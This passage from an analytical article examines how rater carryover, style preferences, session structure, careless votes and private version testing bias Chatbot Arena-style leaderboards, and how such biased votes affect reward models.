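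Surge AI has a stronger argument when it says that statistical corrections can't repair careless votes. Style control can subtract the average advantage of long answers, but it can't show which of two answers was correct if the voter never found out. Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute, since Arena also sells evaluations, but Arena has in effect agreed on this point. Its factuality ranking, launched in July 2026, uses information from outside the votes. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), style control and the factuality ranking address the same worry, but only the factuality ranking measures errors directly.

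To build this ranking, Arena takes a random sample of battles and extracts the claims in each answer that someone could check on the web. AI agents then search for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a larger gap counts as a stronger win. If only one answer makes checkable claims, it ties when they are true overall and loses when they are false. Arena then fits a single set of model strengths to the votes, weighted at 75%, and the factual comparisons, weighted at 25%. The standard ranking ignores the factual checks, so users have to switch this one on.

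By its launch, Arena had checked more than 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 text battles and judged 87% of them true. Models that people preferred were only slightly more factual than others, and most of the top models lost points as the weight on factuality increased. A high preference score is therefore weak evidence that a model's claims are accurate, much as Surge AI argues.

Style may not be the reason, since voters may miss errors in plain answers just as often. The measure is also an imperfect guide to usefulness. A refusal contains no false claims but doesn't help the user, and Arena itself calls the checks pedantic, since an answer can be very useful even if a tenth of its claims are wrong.

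Arena could use the checked battles to look for a halo effect more directly. If there is one, a false claim should lose an answer fewer votes when the answer is long and well formatted than when it is short and plain, with the models' strengths held equal. Hard questions could produce the same pattern if they tend to get long answers with errors that few voters can spot, so Arena would have to compare questions of similar difficulty.

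## Records of consecutive judgments by the same rater

Style control adjusts for the length and layout of two answers but not for the user's earlier judgments. To look for carryover, researchers need records that keep each person's judgments in order. Much of the direct evidence comes from paid annotation, in which crowd workers label one item after another to produce data for training or testing language software.

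### How one label affects the next

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, examined four annotation tasks with a regression like the one for the asylum judges, but with the correct answer added:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁Yₜ₋₁ + β₂Gₜ + error

Yₜ and Yₜ₋₁ are now a worker's labels for the current and previous items, and Gₜ is the experts' label for the current item. Even if workers make mistakes, β₁ should again be zero if they consider only the current item. A positive β₁ means that labels shift towards the previous label, and a negative β₁ means that they shift away from it.

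Two of the tasks had only two possible answers. Workers judged whether one sentence followed from another in the first task, and which of two events had happened first in the second. Among workers who agreed with the experts at least 60% of the time, β₁ was −0.169 for the sentence task and −0.567 for the event task. When both labels were otherwise equally likely, workers were therefore less likely to choose a label if they had just given it than if they had just given the other one, by about 4 percentage points in the sentence task and 14 in the event task.

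When Mathur and colleagues included all workers, neither coefficient differed reliably from zero. Some workers may have given every item in a batch the same label, perhaps to finish quickly, which would hide other workers' tendency to move away from their previous label. When such workers were excluded, the coefficients were negative again. That tendency could come from the gambler's fallacy or from contrast, and the regression doesn't separate the two.

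These results are less certain than their significance tests suggest, because all ten workers on a batch saw the items in the same order. If an item that people tend to label "true" happens to follow one they tend to label "false", all ten workers will tend to switch from "false" to "true" at that point, even if no label influenced the next. The experts' labels correct for which answer is right, but not for how likely workers are to choose the wrong one.

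Ratings on a scale moved in the opposite direction. Workers used a 100-point slider to rate how well English translations of Spanish news captured the meaning of a reference text. Each batch had 100 translations, at least 15 raters and hidden checks, such as repeated items and deliberately damaged translations. Mathur and colleagues used these checks to classify raters as good, moderate or bad. The table gives β₁ for each group, for the whole batch and each third of it.

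| Raters | Whole batch | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.030 | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.015 |
| Moderate | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| Bad | 0.192 | 0.179 | 0.173 | 0.225 |

Among good raters, a previous score one standard deviation higher was associated with a current score only 0.03 standard deviations higher. The effect faded as they worked through the batch, perhaps because they were still learning how to use the scale at the start. Among bad raters, the effect was more than six times as strong and didn't fade. Their scores were also much less closely related to translation quality, so they may have been repeating their earlier scores more than judging the translations.

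The 0.03 figure probably understates the effect. The translations had no expert scores, so the regression used the average of the good raters' scores as the true value. If a poor translation lowered everyone's opinion of the next one, it would have lowered that average too, and the lower score would have counted as correct.

Mathur and colleagues grouped translations by whether the previous translation had received a low, middling or high score. With one rater per translation, those that followed a high score scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low one. The gap was still 0.12 when they averaged the scores of 15 raters, because all 15 had seen the same translation just before. Each translation system's average score should still be roughly right, since the order of the systems was random. But scores for individual translations remain biased, and anyone who controlled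 the order could raise a system's scores by always placing its translations after good ones.

In the fourth task, workers rated news headlines for six emotions and for how positive they were. A headline's rating for an emotion did not reliably depend on the previous headline's rating for the same emotion. Mathur and colleagues suggest that the six other ratings in between may have interrupted the effect, although the dataset was also small. If they are right, the pauses between votes on Arena could weaken carryover too.

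### Changes over a whole batch

Judgments can also change gradually over a batch, regardless of the previous item. For *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) had 908 Americans label batches of 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. The fiftieth tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labeled hateful and 4.5 points less likely to be labeled offensive. The researchers had sorted 3,000 tweets into random batches in random order, so early and late tweets should otherwise have received the same labels on average.

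Raters may have become tired or bored, or they may have grown used to nasty tweets, so that the next one seemed milder by contrast. Beck and colleagues could not separate these explanations because all 15 raters of a given tweet saw it in the same position.

That design also makes the decline less certain. The published margins of error were calculated as if the 44,550 labels were independent, but the labels cover only 3,000 tweets, and people often agree about a tweet. If two raters' labels for the same tweet had a correlation of 0.3, the margins should be about 2.3 times as wide. The decline in hate-speech labels could then be due to chance, while the decline in offensive-language labels would still just reach statistical significance.

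In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) had two people rate 250 texts for subjectivity a second time after four months, and then interviewed them. One annotator thought that several subjective texts in a row might have made them look for signs of objectivity and rate the next text as more objective, which would be a contrast effect. People often misjudge what has influenced them, as the students who watched the cold lecturer did, so this account is only a reason to test for contrast.

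### Which carryover cancels in a pairwise vote

Most of these workers judged one item at a time. To see what would survive in a battle, let h_A and h_B be the amounts that earlier judgments add to the appeal of answers A and B:

P(A beats B) = σ((β_A − β_B) + (h_A − h_B)).

A raised standard lowers h_A and h_B equally, so the second bracket stays at zero and the vote does not change. The gap in the translation scores would also disappear if raters had chosen between two translations of one sentence and the previous item had shifted their opinion of both equally. A growing reluctance to call anything offensive would cancel out too if raters had to pick the more offensive of two tweets.

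Strong answers can raise a rater's standard and lead to more "both bad" votes on later comparisons. An analyst could test for this by counting these votes after strong and weak answers, but the prompts being compared would have to be similar. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang et al., 2025) reports that ties are more common on very easy and highly objective prompts, and a follow-up question may be easier than the one that opened the conversation.

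Carryover tied to a side of the screen does not cancel within a vote. Judging which of two events came first, a task that resembles an Arena battle, produced the strongest swings. If Arena users alternated between left and right just as strongly, the habit would average out across models because Arena places them at random. It would only make the models look slightly more alike, so a true lead of 100 Arena points would appear as about 98.

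Carryover tied to a company's name or to a style can distort results more. If users still favor the last winner, the next answer from the same company, or one that looks similar, gets a larger h than its rival. This effect does not average out, because some companies and styles win more often than others. If long answers usually win, users will usually carry a preference for long answers into the next battle.

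### How Arena links one vote to the next

Arena began recording consecutive votes by the same user when it launched a new interface in May 2025. Users could ask a follow-up question after voting and judge a new pair of answers in the same conversation. In the data Arena released that July, each vote has a session number and an evaluation order, which is its place among the votes in one continuous conversation. The longest session had 118 votes, but most had one, and the average was about 1.4.

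According to LMArena, when a user votes for one answer, the site gives both of the next two models that answer as part of the conversation and leaves out the losing one. After a tie or a vote for "both bad", each new model instead receives the earlier answer from its own side of the screen.

Suppose a user asks for a cover letter, prefers Claude's version to Gemini's, learns both models' names and asks for something shorter. Two new models then each shorten Claude's letter. When the user votes again, they remember the first two letters and the names of the models that wrote them. Both new answers also build on Claude's text, though Anthropic may not have made either of the new models.

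Roughly 30% of votes come after the first in a session, and these later votes count towards the leaderboard. To measure their influence, LMArena compared scores based on first votes alone with scores based on all votes, adjusting both for style. Including the later votes lowered the score of every Gemini model. It also noticeably lowered the scores of o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B, and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. These comparisons understate the difference between first and later votes, because most of the votes in the full set are also first votes. If including the later votes lowers a model's score by 3 points, its score in the later votes alone must be about 10 points lower than in the first votes.

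### Why scores changed after the first vote

Differences in tasks, rather than carryover, may explain part of the change. People who ask follow-up questions probably have different tasks from people who leave after one answer, and a model can be better at some tasks than others. Comparing the first and second votes within sessions that continued would remove much of this difference.

Models may also differ in how well they handle long conversations. LMArena favours this explanation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which won more often in later votes than in first ones. If this is right, the higher win rate in later votes reflects a real strength that first votes don't measure.

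LMArena links Gemini's decline between the first and second votes to the inherited text. In battles where the previous winner was also a Gemini model, Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance fell much less between the two votes than it did overall, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell even less. LMArena concludes that Gemini models work better when the conversation so far comes mainly from other Gemini models.

But choosing battles in this way also selects users who have just voted for Gemini. They may like its answers in general, may have come to like its style during the last battle, or may think more highly of the company after its name was revealed. Any of these would help the next Gemini model even if the inherited text did not affect what it wrote.

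In the same check, the win rates of OpenAI's models sometimes rose and sometimes fell when the previous winner came from the same family. If raters were generally loyal to the last winner's company, OpenAI's models should have benefited too. A preference for a particular style could better explain the mixed results if OpenAI's models varied more in style than Google's did, but LMArena did not measure this.

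Users' loyalty to the winner of their last battle also can't explain why Gemini lost ground overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the strongest models of 2025 and must have won many first votes, so Gemini models should have gained more than most from any such loyalty. Either the effect was weak or something else outweighed it.

Tests without human raters show that models write differently when they continue a conversation another model began. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model handle the early turns of a conversation and another write the last reply. They compared that reply with the one the second model gave after handling the earlier turns itself. They tested nine models on two benchmarks, with 200 conversations for each, and scored the results with software. On the benchmark that tests whether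 a model keeps following instructions as they accumulate, 18 of the 72 possible switches made a statistically significant difference, compared with about four expected by chance.

The directions do not match Arena's, however. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on that benchmark after other models' turns than after its own, by 4.5 to 8.6 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model than the one in Arena's data, usually did slightly worse. The score also depends on whether the earlier turns obeyed the instructions, so Gemini may have gained simply because other models had made fewer mistakes. On the other benchmark, which involves answering questions about a passage, switching between GPT-5 models made almost no difference. How well a model continues from another model's text therefore seems to depend on the task, and these results neither confirm nor rule out LMArena's explanation.

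Giving both models the winning answer could also narrow the gap between a strong model and a weak one, since the weak one would have a good example to follow. Khraishi and colleagues found that the success rate of GPT-5-nano, a small model, was 13 percentage points higher after Claude Sonnet's turns than after its own. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) reports a related result for AI agents that took over another model's unfinished software task. A weaker model did best when it could see the stronger model's earlier work, while a stronger model recovered the most quality when it could not see the weaker model's.

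This could explain why Gemini fell and Llama 4 Maverick rose, but it doesn't fit every case. Llama 4 Maverick and o4-mini shared last place in the ranking that Scale AI published two months later, yet on Arena the later votes helped Llama 4 Maverick and hurt o4-mini.

### A test that could separate the explanations

Arena's rule for ties makes it possible to isolate the effect of the inherited text. Suppose a Gemini answer on the left ties with a Claude answer on the right, and one of the two new models is also a Gemini. The new Gemini continues Gemini's text if it appears on the left and Claude's if it appears on the right. Its side is random, and the user has read the same answers and seen the same names in both cases. If Gemini models win more often when they inherit Gemini's text, the text must be the cause, either because the model writes better when continuing it or because the model's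 answer reads more smoothly after it.

The losing answer is just as useful after a clear win. Neither new model receives it, but the user remembers it and has seen which model wrote it. If models from the losing company then do worse than usual, inherited text can't be the reason.

An analyst could combine both comparisons in one regression on the votes after the first:

log-odds that the left answer wins = (β_L − β_R) + (δ_L − δ_R) + f(F_L − F_R) + w(W_L − W_R) + x(X_L − X_R).

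L and R are the models on the left and right. β is a model's strength in first votes, and δ is the change in that strength later in a conversation. F is 1 for a model that inherits text from its own company, W is 1 if its company won the last battle, and X is 1 if its company lost it. F, W and X are otherwise 0.

After a clear win, F and W are always equal because both models inherit the winner's text, so those votes give only the sum f + w. After a tie there is no winner, so W is 0 for both models and the votes give f alone. Subtracting f from f + w gives w, the part of the last winner's advantage that comes from the user.

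Both w and x would still include the rater's lasting taste. Someone who rejects Gemini twice may dislike its answers to that kind of question. Taste should connect the first vote with the third about as strongly as with the second, whereas carryover should fade, so the analyst should compare the connection between votes one step apart with the connection between votes two steps apart.

Separating the effect of style from that of the name is harder, since models from one company tend to write alike. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, measured how similarly models worded their answers in Arena's data. Pairs from the same company but different generations were 0.8 to 0.9 standard deviations more alike than the average pair, and versions of the same model were 2.4 to 3.0 more alike. An analyst could add this similarity to the regression and test whether the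 company still had an effect. The similarity should be measured on answers from first votes, because a new model may copy the style of the text it inherits. Any remaining company effect could still reflect some feature of style that the measure did not capture.

Sample size is another limit. Bakshi and colleagues count 135,634 votes in the 2025 release, so only about 40,000 come after the first in a session. Perhaps a third of those follow a tie or "both bad", and only some of that third involve a new model from the same company as exactly one of the two earlier models. With 3,000 suitable votes, the tie comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 percentage points and would probably miss a smaller one. People who call a tie may also differ from people who pick a winner, which would distort the subtraction.

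The votes are also anonymous and come with no demographic information, according to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026). An analyst can link the votes within a session but has to assume that one person cast them all, and can't recognise that person in a later session.

An older Arena log avoids some of these problems. It holds 1.8 million votes from April 2023 to August 2024, before the interface allowed follow-up battles, so a battle should not contain text carried over from the previous one. Bakshi and colleagues grouped its votes by voter, so researchers could check whether people who voted for a company's model were more likely to choose that company again in their next battle than in a much later one.

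No published study seems to have run either test. Bakshi and colleagues used both sets of votes to study whether people distinguish between closely related models more sharply than the Bradley–Terry formula predicts.

### The effect of the previous model in direct chats

Arena has since found that the model that wrote a conversation's earlier turns also affects votes in its direct mode, where users chat with one model they have picked by name. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of these sessions into battles between two randomly chosen models, and users return to their ordinary chat after voting (Arena, 2026). When Arena began counting these votes in May, it reported that models had an advantage if they came from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier turns.

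This is the clearest public sign that what came before a battle can favour one company over another. The possible causes are the same as for the Gemini result, but taste is an even more likely one here because these users had chosen the earlier model themselves. They also knew its name and had just read its answers, which should make a related model easier to recognise.

Arena added a term for a shared organisation to the regressions behind its text, vision, search and document rankings, but did not publish the size of the effect. The correction is reasonable whatever causes the effect, since a model shouldn't score higher just because the battle interrupted a chat with another model from the same company. But a single term applies the same correction to every company, and the 2025 results for Gemini and OpenAI suggest that the benefit may differ between companies. Arena describes the correction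 only for battles in direct chats, although ordinary follow-up battles could have the same bias.

Scale AI's SEAL Showdown has a similar problem by design, since each comparison includes the model that the user was already talking to. That model may have an advantage because the user is used to it and because it is continuing its own text, or a disadvantage because its rival is new to the user. Scale AI adjusts for this but does not report the size of the effect. Long runs of votes are less of a concern there, because users with fewer than 20 battles account for 95.3% of the total.

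Arena's ordinary battles seem to work much as they did in 2025. Arena's help page, updated in November 2026, describes the same sequence, in which the user votes, sees the models' names and gets new models. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) lists no change to this sequence between May and late October. It is less clear what earlier text the new models now receive, because Arena's FAQ says that earlier context "may not carry over" between match-ups. Anyone testing newer votes would first need to check which conversation each model received.

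### Changing the order and using first votes

For paid annotation, Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker the items in a separate random order. When 15 raters share one order, the same earlier translation shifts all 15 scores in the same direction. With separate orders, that translation comes just before the one being scored for about one rater in 15 or fewer. A
difference of 0.18 standard deviations in that rater's score would add only about 0.012 to the average. Carryover still affects each judgment, but it becomes random error that shrinks as more people rate the item. Beck and colleagues also advise random ordering, and ask researchers to document how they collected their labels.

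Counterbalancing achieves this more exactly when there are only a few comparisons. The researcher chooses a balanced set of orders and gives each order to the same number of raters. Four comparisons, for example, need only four orders: 1-2-4-3, 2-3-1-4, 3-4-2-1 and 4-1-3-2. Each comparison appears once in every position and comes immediately after each of the others once. Half the raters should also see the two answers with their sides swapped. For a batch of 100 comparisons, separate random orders are simpler.

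Neither method suits Arena's conversations, because users write their own prompts and a follow-up question makes no sense before the question it follows. Arena could count only the first vote in each session, as LMArena did when it described the topics and languages in its data. This would remove inherited text and most carryover from the ranking, but some carryover may remain from votes the user cast in earlier sessions that day.

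Dropping 30% of the votes would make confidence intervals about 20% wider, which would matter little for models with many votes. The bigger problem is that the ranking would reflect less of how models perform in long conversations. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet really was better at them, first votes alone would underrate it for people who work through a task over many turns. Arena could avoid this by publishing separate scores for first and later votes.

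If Arena keeps all the votes in one ranking, it should calculate the confidence intervals by resampling whole sessions rather than single votes, because votes from the same session are not independent.

Arena could determine whether revealing model names affects later votes by withholding all names until the user has finished, in a random half of sessions. If the last winner's company gained less in those sessions than in the others, the reveal must have caused the difference. Arena could also start some follow-up battles from the losing answer instead of the winning one, which would show how much the inherited text affects the next vote when the user's previous choice is the same.

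## How much biased votes change a ranking

How much a bias changes a leaderboard depends on how strongly it sways each vote, how many of a model's battles it affects, and whether it consistently favours the same model. A strong bias that helps and hurts every model equally often can leave the order almost unchanged, while a weaker one that always helps the same model can lift it above several others.

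### Which biases average out

Suppose that something other than quality adds 0.3 to an answer's log-odds of winning. In an even match, its chance of winning rises from 50% to σ(0.3), or about 57%. The effect on the model's score is roughly

change in Arena points ≈ 173.7 × (average push towards the model − average push towards its opponents).

The number 173.7 is 400 / ln 10. The averages cover all of the model's battles, counting the push as zero in those the bias doesn't affect. The approximation works best for small pushes and close matches.

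If the push comes from a style the model uses in every answer and its opponents don't use, the average is the full 0.3 and the model gains about 52 points. Arena's 2024 length coefficient implies a slightly smaller gain, 43 points, for an answer one unit longer.

Suppose the same push comes from a company name that the user has just seen revealed. About 30% of votes follow an earlier vote in the same session. If in a sixth of those cases the user had just seen the model's company win, the name would help the model in 5% of its battles. The average push would be 0.015, worth 2.6 points, and the name would change the result of only about one battle in 270. If opponents got the same help from their own companies' names in 3% of the model's battles, the model's net gain would be about 1 point.

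A preference for the first, or left-hand, answer averages out to zero but makes models look more alike. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the size of this effect for AI judges, and the same algebra applies to people. Let D be the chance of picking the first of two equally good answers minus the chance of picking the second. When models are close in strength, the gaps between them shrink by a factor of about 1 − D². A push of 0.3 in log-odds towards the first answer gives a D of 0.15 and shrinks the gaps by only about 2%. If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time, D is 0.8 and a true lead of 100 points appears as about 36.

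Random pairing removes a bias only if the bias is unrelated to the model. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the regression reweights battles so that scores stay unbiased no matter how often the site selects each model. This reweighting corrects for uneven pairing but can't correct for a style that raters overvalue, because that style is present whichever battles count more.

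*CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) calculates how fast the random part of the error shrinks as votes accumulate. When two models play only each other n times, the 95% margin of error on the gap between them is at least 681/√n points. That minimum is 68 points after 100 votes, 22 after 1,000 and 7 after 10,000. More votes do not reduce a style advantage of 52 points.

### Error bars for whole sessions

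The 681/√n formula treats every vote as independent, which votes from the same session are not.

Suppose two models meet 1,000 times, in 250 sessions of four votes each. If the votes are independent, the margin is 22 points. If every user votes the same way all four times, there are really only 250 separate opinions, and the margin is 43 points. Between these extremes, the variance grows by a factor of

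1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of votes per session and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9 and the margin is about 30 points.

An analyst can make the correction without knowing the correlation, by resampling whole sessions:

1. Draw 250 sessions at random from the original 250, allowing repeats.
2. Keep every vote in each session drawn, and count a session twice if it comes up twice.
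3. Fit the Bradley–Terry model and record the gap between the two models.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

If users vote alike within a session, the gaps will vary more from one repetition to the next and the range will be wider. Resampling single votes instead would break up the sessions and give the 22-point margin again.

Kovuru and Jannu reach a similar result with a formula. Their site, CoArena, asks people to compare AI agents that operate a computer, and they group the votes by judge. For each vote they take the result minus the predicted probability, and add up these surprises for each judge:

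u = Σ (y − p)x.

Here y is the result, p is the prediction, and x is the row of numbers that marks the two competitors. They then estimate the uncertainty of the scores as

G/(G − 1) × H⁻¹ (Σ u uᵀ) H⁻¹,

where G is the number of judges and H measures how much information the votes contain. If one judge's surprises all point the same way, they add up before the formula squares them, which widens the interval. Kovuru and Jannu publish no interval unless there are more judges than scores to estimate. In their example of five systems and 211 votes, they could publish intervals if 211 people had voted, but not if three had.

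The correction may be small for Arena, because few of its sessions contain several votes on the same model. It should be larger for paid annotation and for SEAL Showdown, where one model appears in all of a user's comparisons.

Grouping votes by user would catch more of the correlation than grouping them by session. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) counted about 53,000 votes from 19,000 IP addresses in Arena's first three months, an average of nearly three each. But analysts often do neither kind of grouping. The basic example in LMArena's public ranking code reads only the two models' names and the winner, so its intervals can't account for correlation within sessions. *What Wins a Vote?*, which uses data from the French site, resamples battles individually and notes that its additional check by week doesn't replace grouping votes by user.

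### Careless votes

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, simulated the effect of voters who don't care which answer wins. They took about 55,000 Arena votes on 64 models, treated the resulting ranking as correct, and replaced some votes with random ones. When they replaced 10%, Llama-2-13b rose from 39th to 34th and Mistral-7b fell from 36th to 41st. The third model they followed, Llama-2-7b, stayed 21st.

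These moves look like chance. Llama-2-13b fell two places when 5% of the votes were random, but rose five when 10% were. The three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the battles, so a few changed votes could shift their ranks.

On average, random votes pull win rates towards 50%. If 10% of votes were random, a true lead of 100 points would look like about 90, and the ranking would stay mostly the same. Biased votes change the ranking more. If the same 10% of votes always went to one model because of its style, that model would win 55% of its otherwise even matches and gain about 35 points.

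Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how many of Arena's votes are careless, and disagreement with other voters is a poor way to find them. When the researchers had four computer science students rate answers to open-ended questions, with clear criteria and unlimited time, the students' agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A site that threw out unusual votes would lose many honest ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing each user's overall ranking of the models with other people's, but most Arena users cast too few votes for that.

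Huang and colleagues showed in an offline simulation that organised groups can also change rankings by consistently voting for or against a chosen model. They ran the simulation while helping Arena strengthen its defences.

### Removing a handful of votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied how few votes an analyst would have to delete to change the leader in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. Testing every possible set of votes would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes and fitted the ranking again. Because they refitted the ranking, every change they report is real, although a smaller set of votes might sometimes be enough.

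| Dataset | Votes removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judges | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench, expert judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

In the most extreme case, two versions of GPT-4 swapped first and second place when the researchers deleted two votes. In those votes, the second-placed version had lost to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. Broderick, the study's senior author, told The Decoder that the users may have clicked the wrong button or not been paying attention.

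A loss to a much weaker model lowers a model's score more than an ordinary loss does. When a model loses a battle it had probability p of winning, its score falls by roughly 173.7 × p divided by the sum of p(1 − p) over all its battles, which is called the information. For a model that has played 1,000 battles with a 70% chance of winning each, the information is 210. Losing a battle it had a 95% chance of winning lowers its score by about 0.8 points, and losing an even match lowers it by about 0.4. If deleting two votes can change the leader, the top two models must have been practically tied. The study shows that their order meant little, but it doesn't show that either score was very inaccurate.

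*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, by Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), supports this reading. In the same Chatbot Arena data, deleting five votes chosen by their method, or reversing three, was enough to change the leader. Random changes of the same kind barely affected the overall order. Producing a new order that held even after allowing for the models' confidence intervals took 13 times as many changes on average.

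Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's ranking is sturdier because experts judged answers to 80 carefully chosen questions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the MT-bench ranking from AI judges was also much sturdier than the Arena rankings. MT-bench compares only six models, so the gaps between the top ones may be larger.

Deleting the most damaging votes is a worst case, and no bias selects votes that precisely. A less precise bias can still change a ranking if it always favours the same model. In the earlier example, the recently revealed name changed fewer than 0.4% of the model's results, which would be enough to separate two tied models by 2.6 points.

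### Private tests and published scores

A score can also be misleading because of what happens before anyone publishes it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company that had submitted its own models to Arena. Their audit covers the conduct of Arena and the developers, not why raters choose one answer over another. The problems it describes could arise even if every rater judged perfectly.

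*The Leaderboard Illusion* mainly objected that developers could test several versions of a model under codenames and publish only the best score. It identified 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google, and called this an undisclosed policy that benefited a few companies. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its testing rules had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the system could handle. LMArena also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere.

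The two sides disagreed most about how many points private testing adds. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in its summary of findings, but about 50 points from testing 20 in its main text. LMArena objected that the result depends on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

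Separating luck from real differences between versions makes the disagreement easier to follow. Suppose a developer submits 50 identical copies of a model and each gets 3,000 votes. The standard error of each score is then about 6 points, and the luckiest copy's score should be about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, too high. That is close to LMArena's figure. The gain shrinks after release because the new votes were not used to select that copy, and another 3,000 votes would roughly halve it.

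Larger gains require versions that really differ in strength. On average, the best of 10 versions is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87. A 100-point gain from 10 versions would therefore need a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a 50-point gain from 20 would need about 27. The two published figures can't both come from the same simulation, and neither measures how much real versions differ.

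Singh and colleagues also tried this on Arena itself. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is consistent with chance. But a developer who published only the better of two such scores would overstate the model's strength by about 6 points on average. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

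LMArena argues that choosing the better version is a good use of a benchmark because it gives users a better model. That is reasonable if votes measure quality, but if raters overvalue some style, choosing among 27 versions by their votes will tend to favour the version that uses that style most. Collecting new votes won't remove that advantage.

The audit also found that Arena showed some models far more often than others. On some days, one Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of battles, while the highest share for any model from Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. LMArena said it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. Showing a model more often doesn't in itself raise its score, but it narrows the error bar and gives the developer more prompts to learn from.

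Part of the dispute over shares of battles came from different definitions of "open". LMArena said open models accounted for 40.9% of battles, not the 8.8% it attributed to the researchers. The published paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models whose weights are public but whose training data or code may not be. Together these make 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

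To estimate how much the extra data could help, the researchers trained a small model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Its win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70% Arena data. LMArena objected that an AI had judged the answers on a fixed set of 500 prompts, so the result doesn't show how many human votes the model would have gained. The objection is fair, although the test prompts came from Arena and the test's rankings closely match Arena's.

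Arena has since adopted some of the suggested changes. It now states openly that developers may test several versions, and it publishes a list of retired models. If a score comes from votes cast during anonymous testing, Arena marks it as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. The new votes correct for most of the luck in the earlier score. Arena still shares an unreleased model's results privately with its developer, who can withdraw the model, so the public doesn't see how many versions did worse.

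### Comparison with current gaps

The table compares these effects with the text ranking of 22 November 2026. The scores come from Arena, except for the 22nd place and the margin of error, which come from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), the Chinese technology site IT之家's weekly report on the rankings.

| Effect or gap | Arena points |
|---|---|
| Style push of 0.3 in every battle | 52 |
| Gap between first and 22nd place | 39 |
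| Gap between first and tenth place | 26 |
| Luck from testing 50 versions, by LMArena's estimate | 11 |
| Gap between first and second place | 7 |
| Margin of error for the leader in early September | ±5 |
| Name push of 0.3 in 5% of battles | under 3 |

The September leader had 27,189 votes. According to IT之家, the runner-up had 72,099 and a margin of ±4, so 44,910 more votes made little difference to the margin.

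A push of 0.3 would have to help the leader in about 13% of its battles, without similar help for its opponents, to create its 7-point lead over the runner-up. Carryover from revealed names is unlikely to affect that many battles, since most votes are the first in their session. It could still determine the order of the models ranked seventh to tenth, which were only 2 points apart.

Style could account for much larger gaps. With margins of ±5, the intervals of the first and tenth models would not overlap, so the leader would rank clearly ahead under Arena's rules. But a voter bias of 0.15 toward the leader's style in every battle, which raises its chance of winning an even match from 50% to 54%, would be enough to produce the whole gap. Style control should remove only the part of that bias due to length and formatting.

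## What preference-trained models learn from biased votes

A bias of 0.3 in log-odds towards one style can raise a model's leaderboard score by at most about 52 points, but it can change most of a chatbot's answers when developers train the chatbot on the same votes. How much the bias affects the chatbot depends on whether the reward model, which learns to predict raters' choices, can link the bias to something in the text.

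### Biases that act as noise and biases that act as reward

A reward model's training data usually leave out the rater's earlier judgments. If carryover from those judgments is unrelated to the content of the current answers, the reward model can't predict it, and the carryover acts like random error in the votes.

Let p be the chance that answer A would beat answer B without carryover, and suppose that carryover reverses a share e of votes whichever answer is better. A then wins with probability

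p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = 0.5 + (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5).

If A's true reward is one unit higher than B's, A wins with probability σ(1), or about 73%, when votes are unbiased. If carryover reverses one vote in ten, A wins only 68% of the time, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.78 instead of 1. Large gaps shrink more. If an answer would win 99% of the time without carryover, the true gap is 4.6, but the model learns a gap of 2.1. The better answer still scores higher as long as carryover reverses fewer than half the votes.

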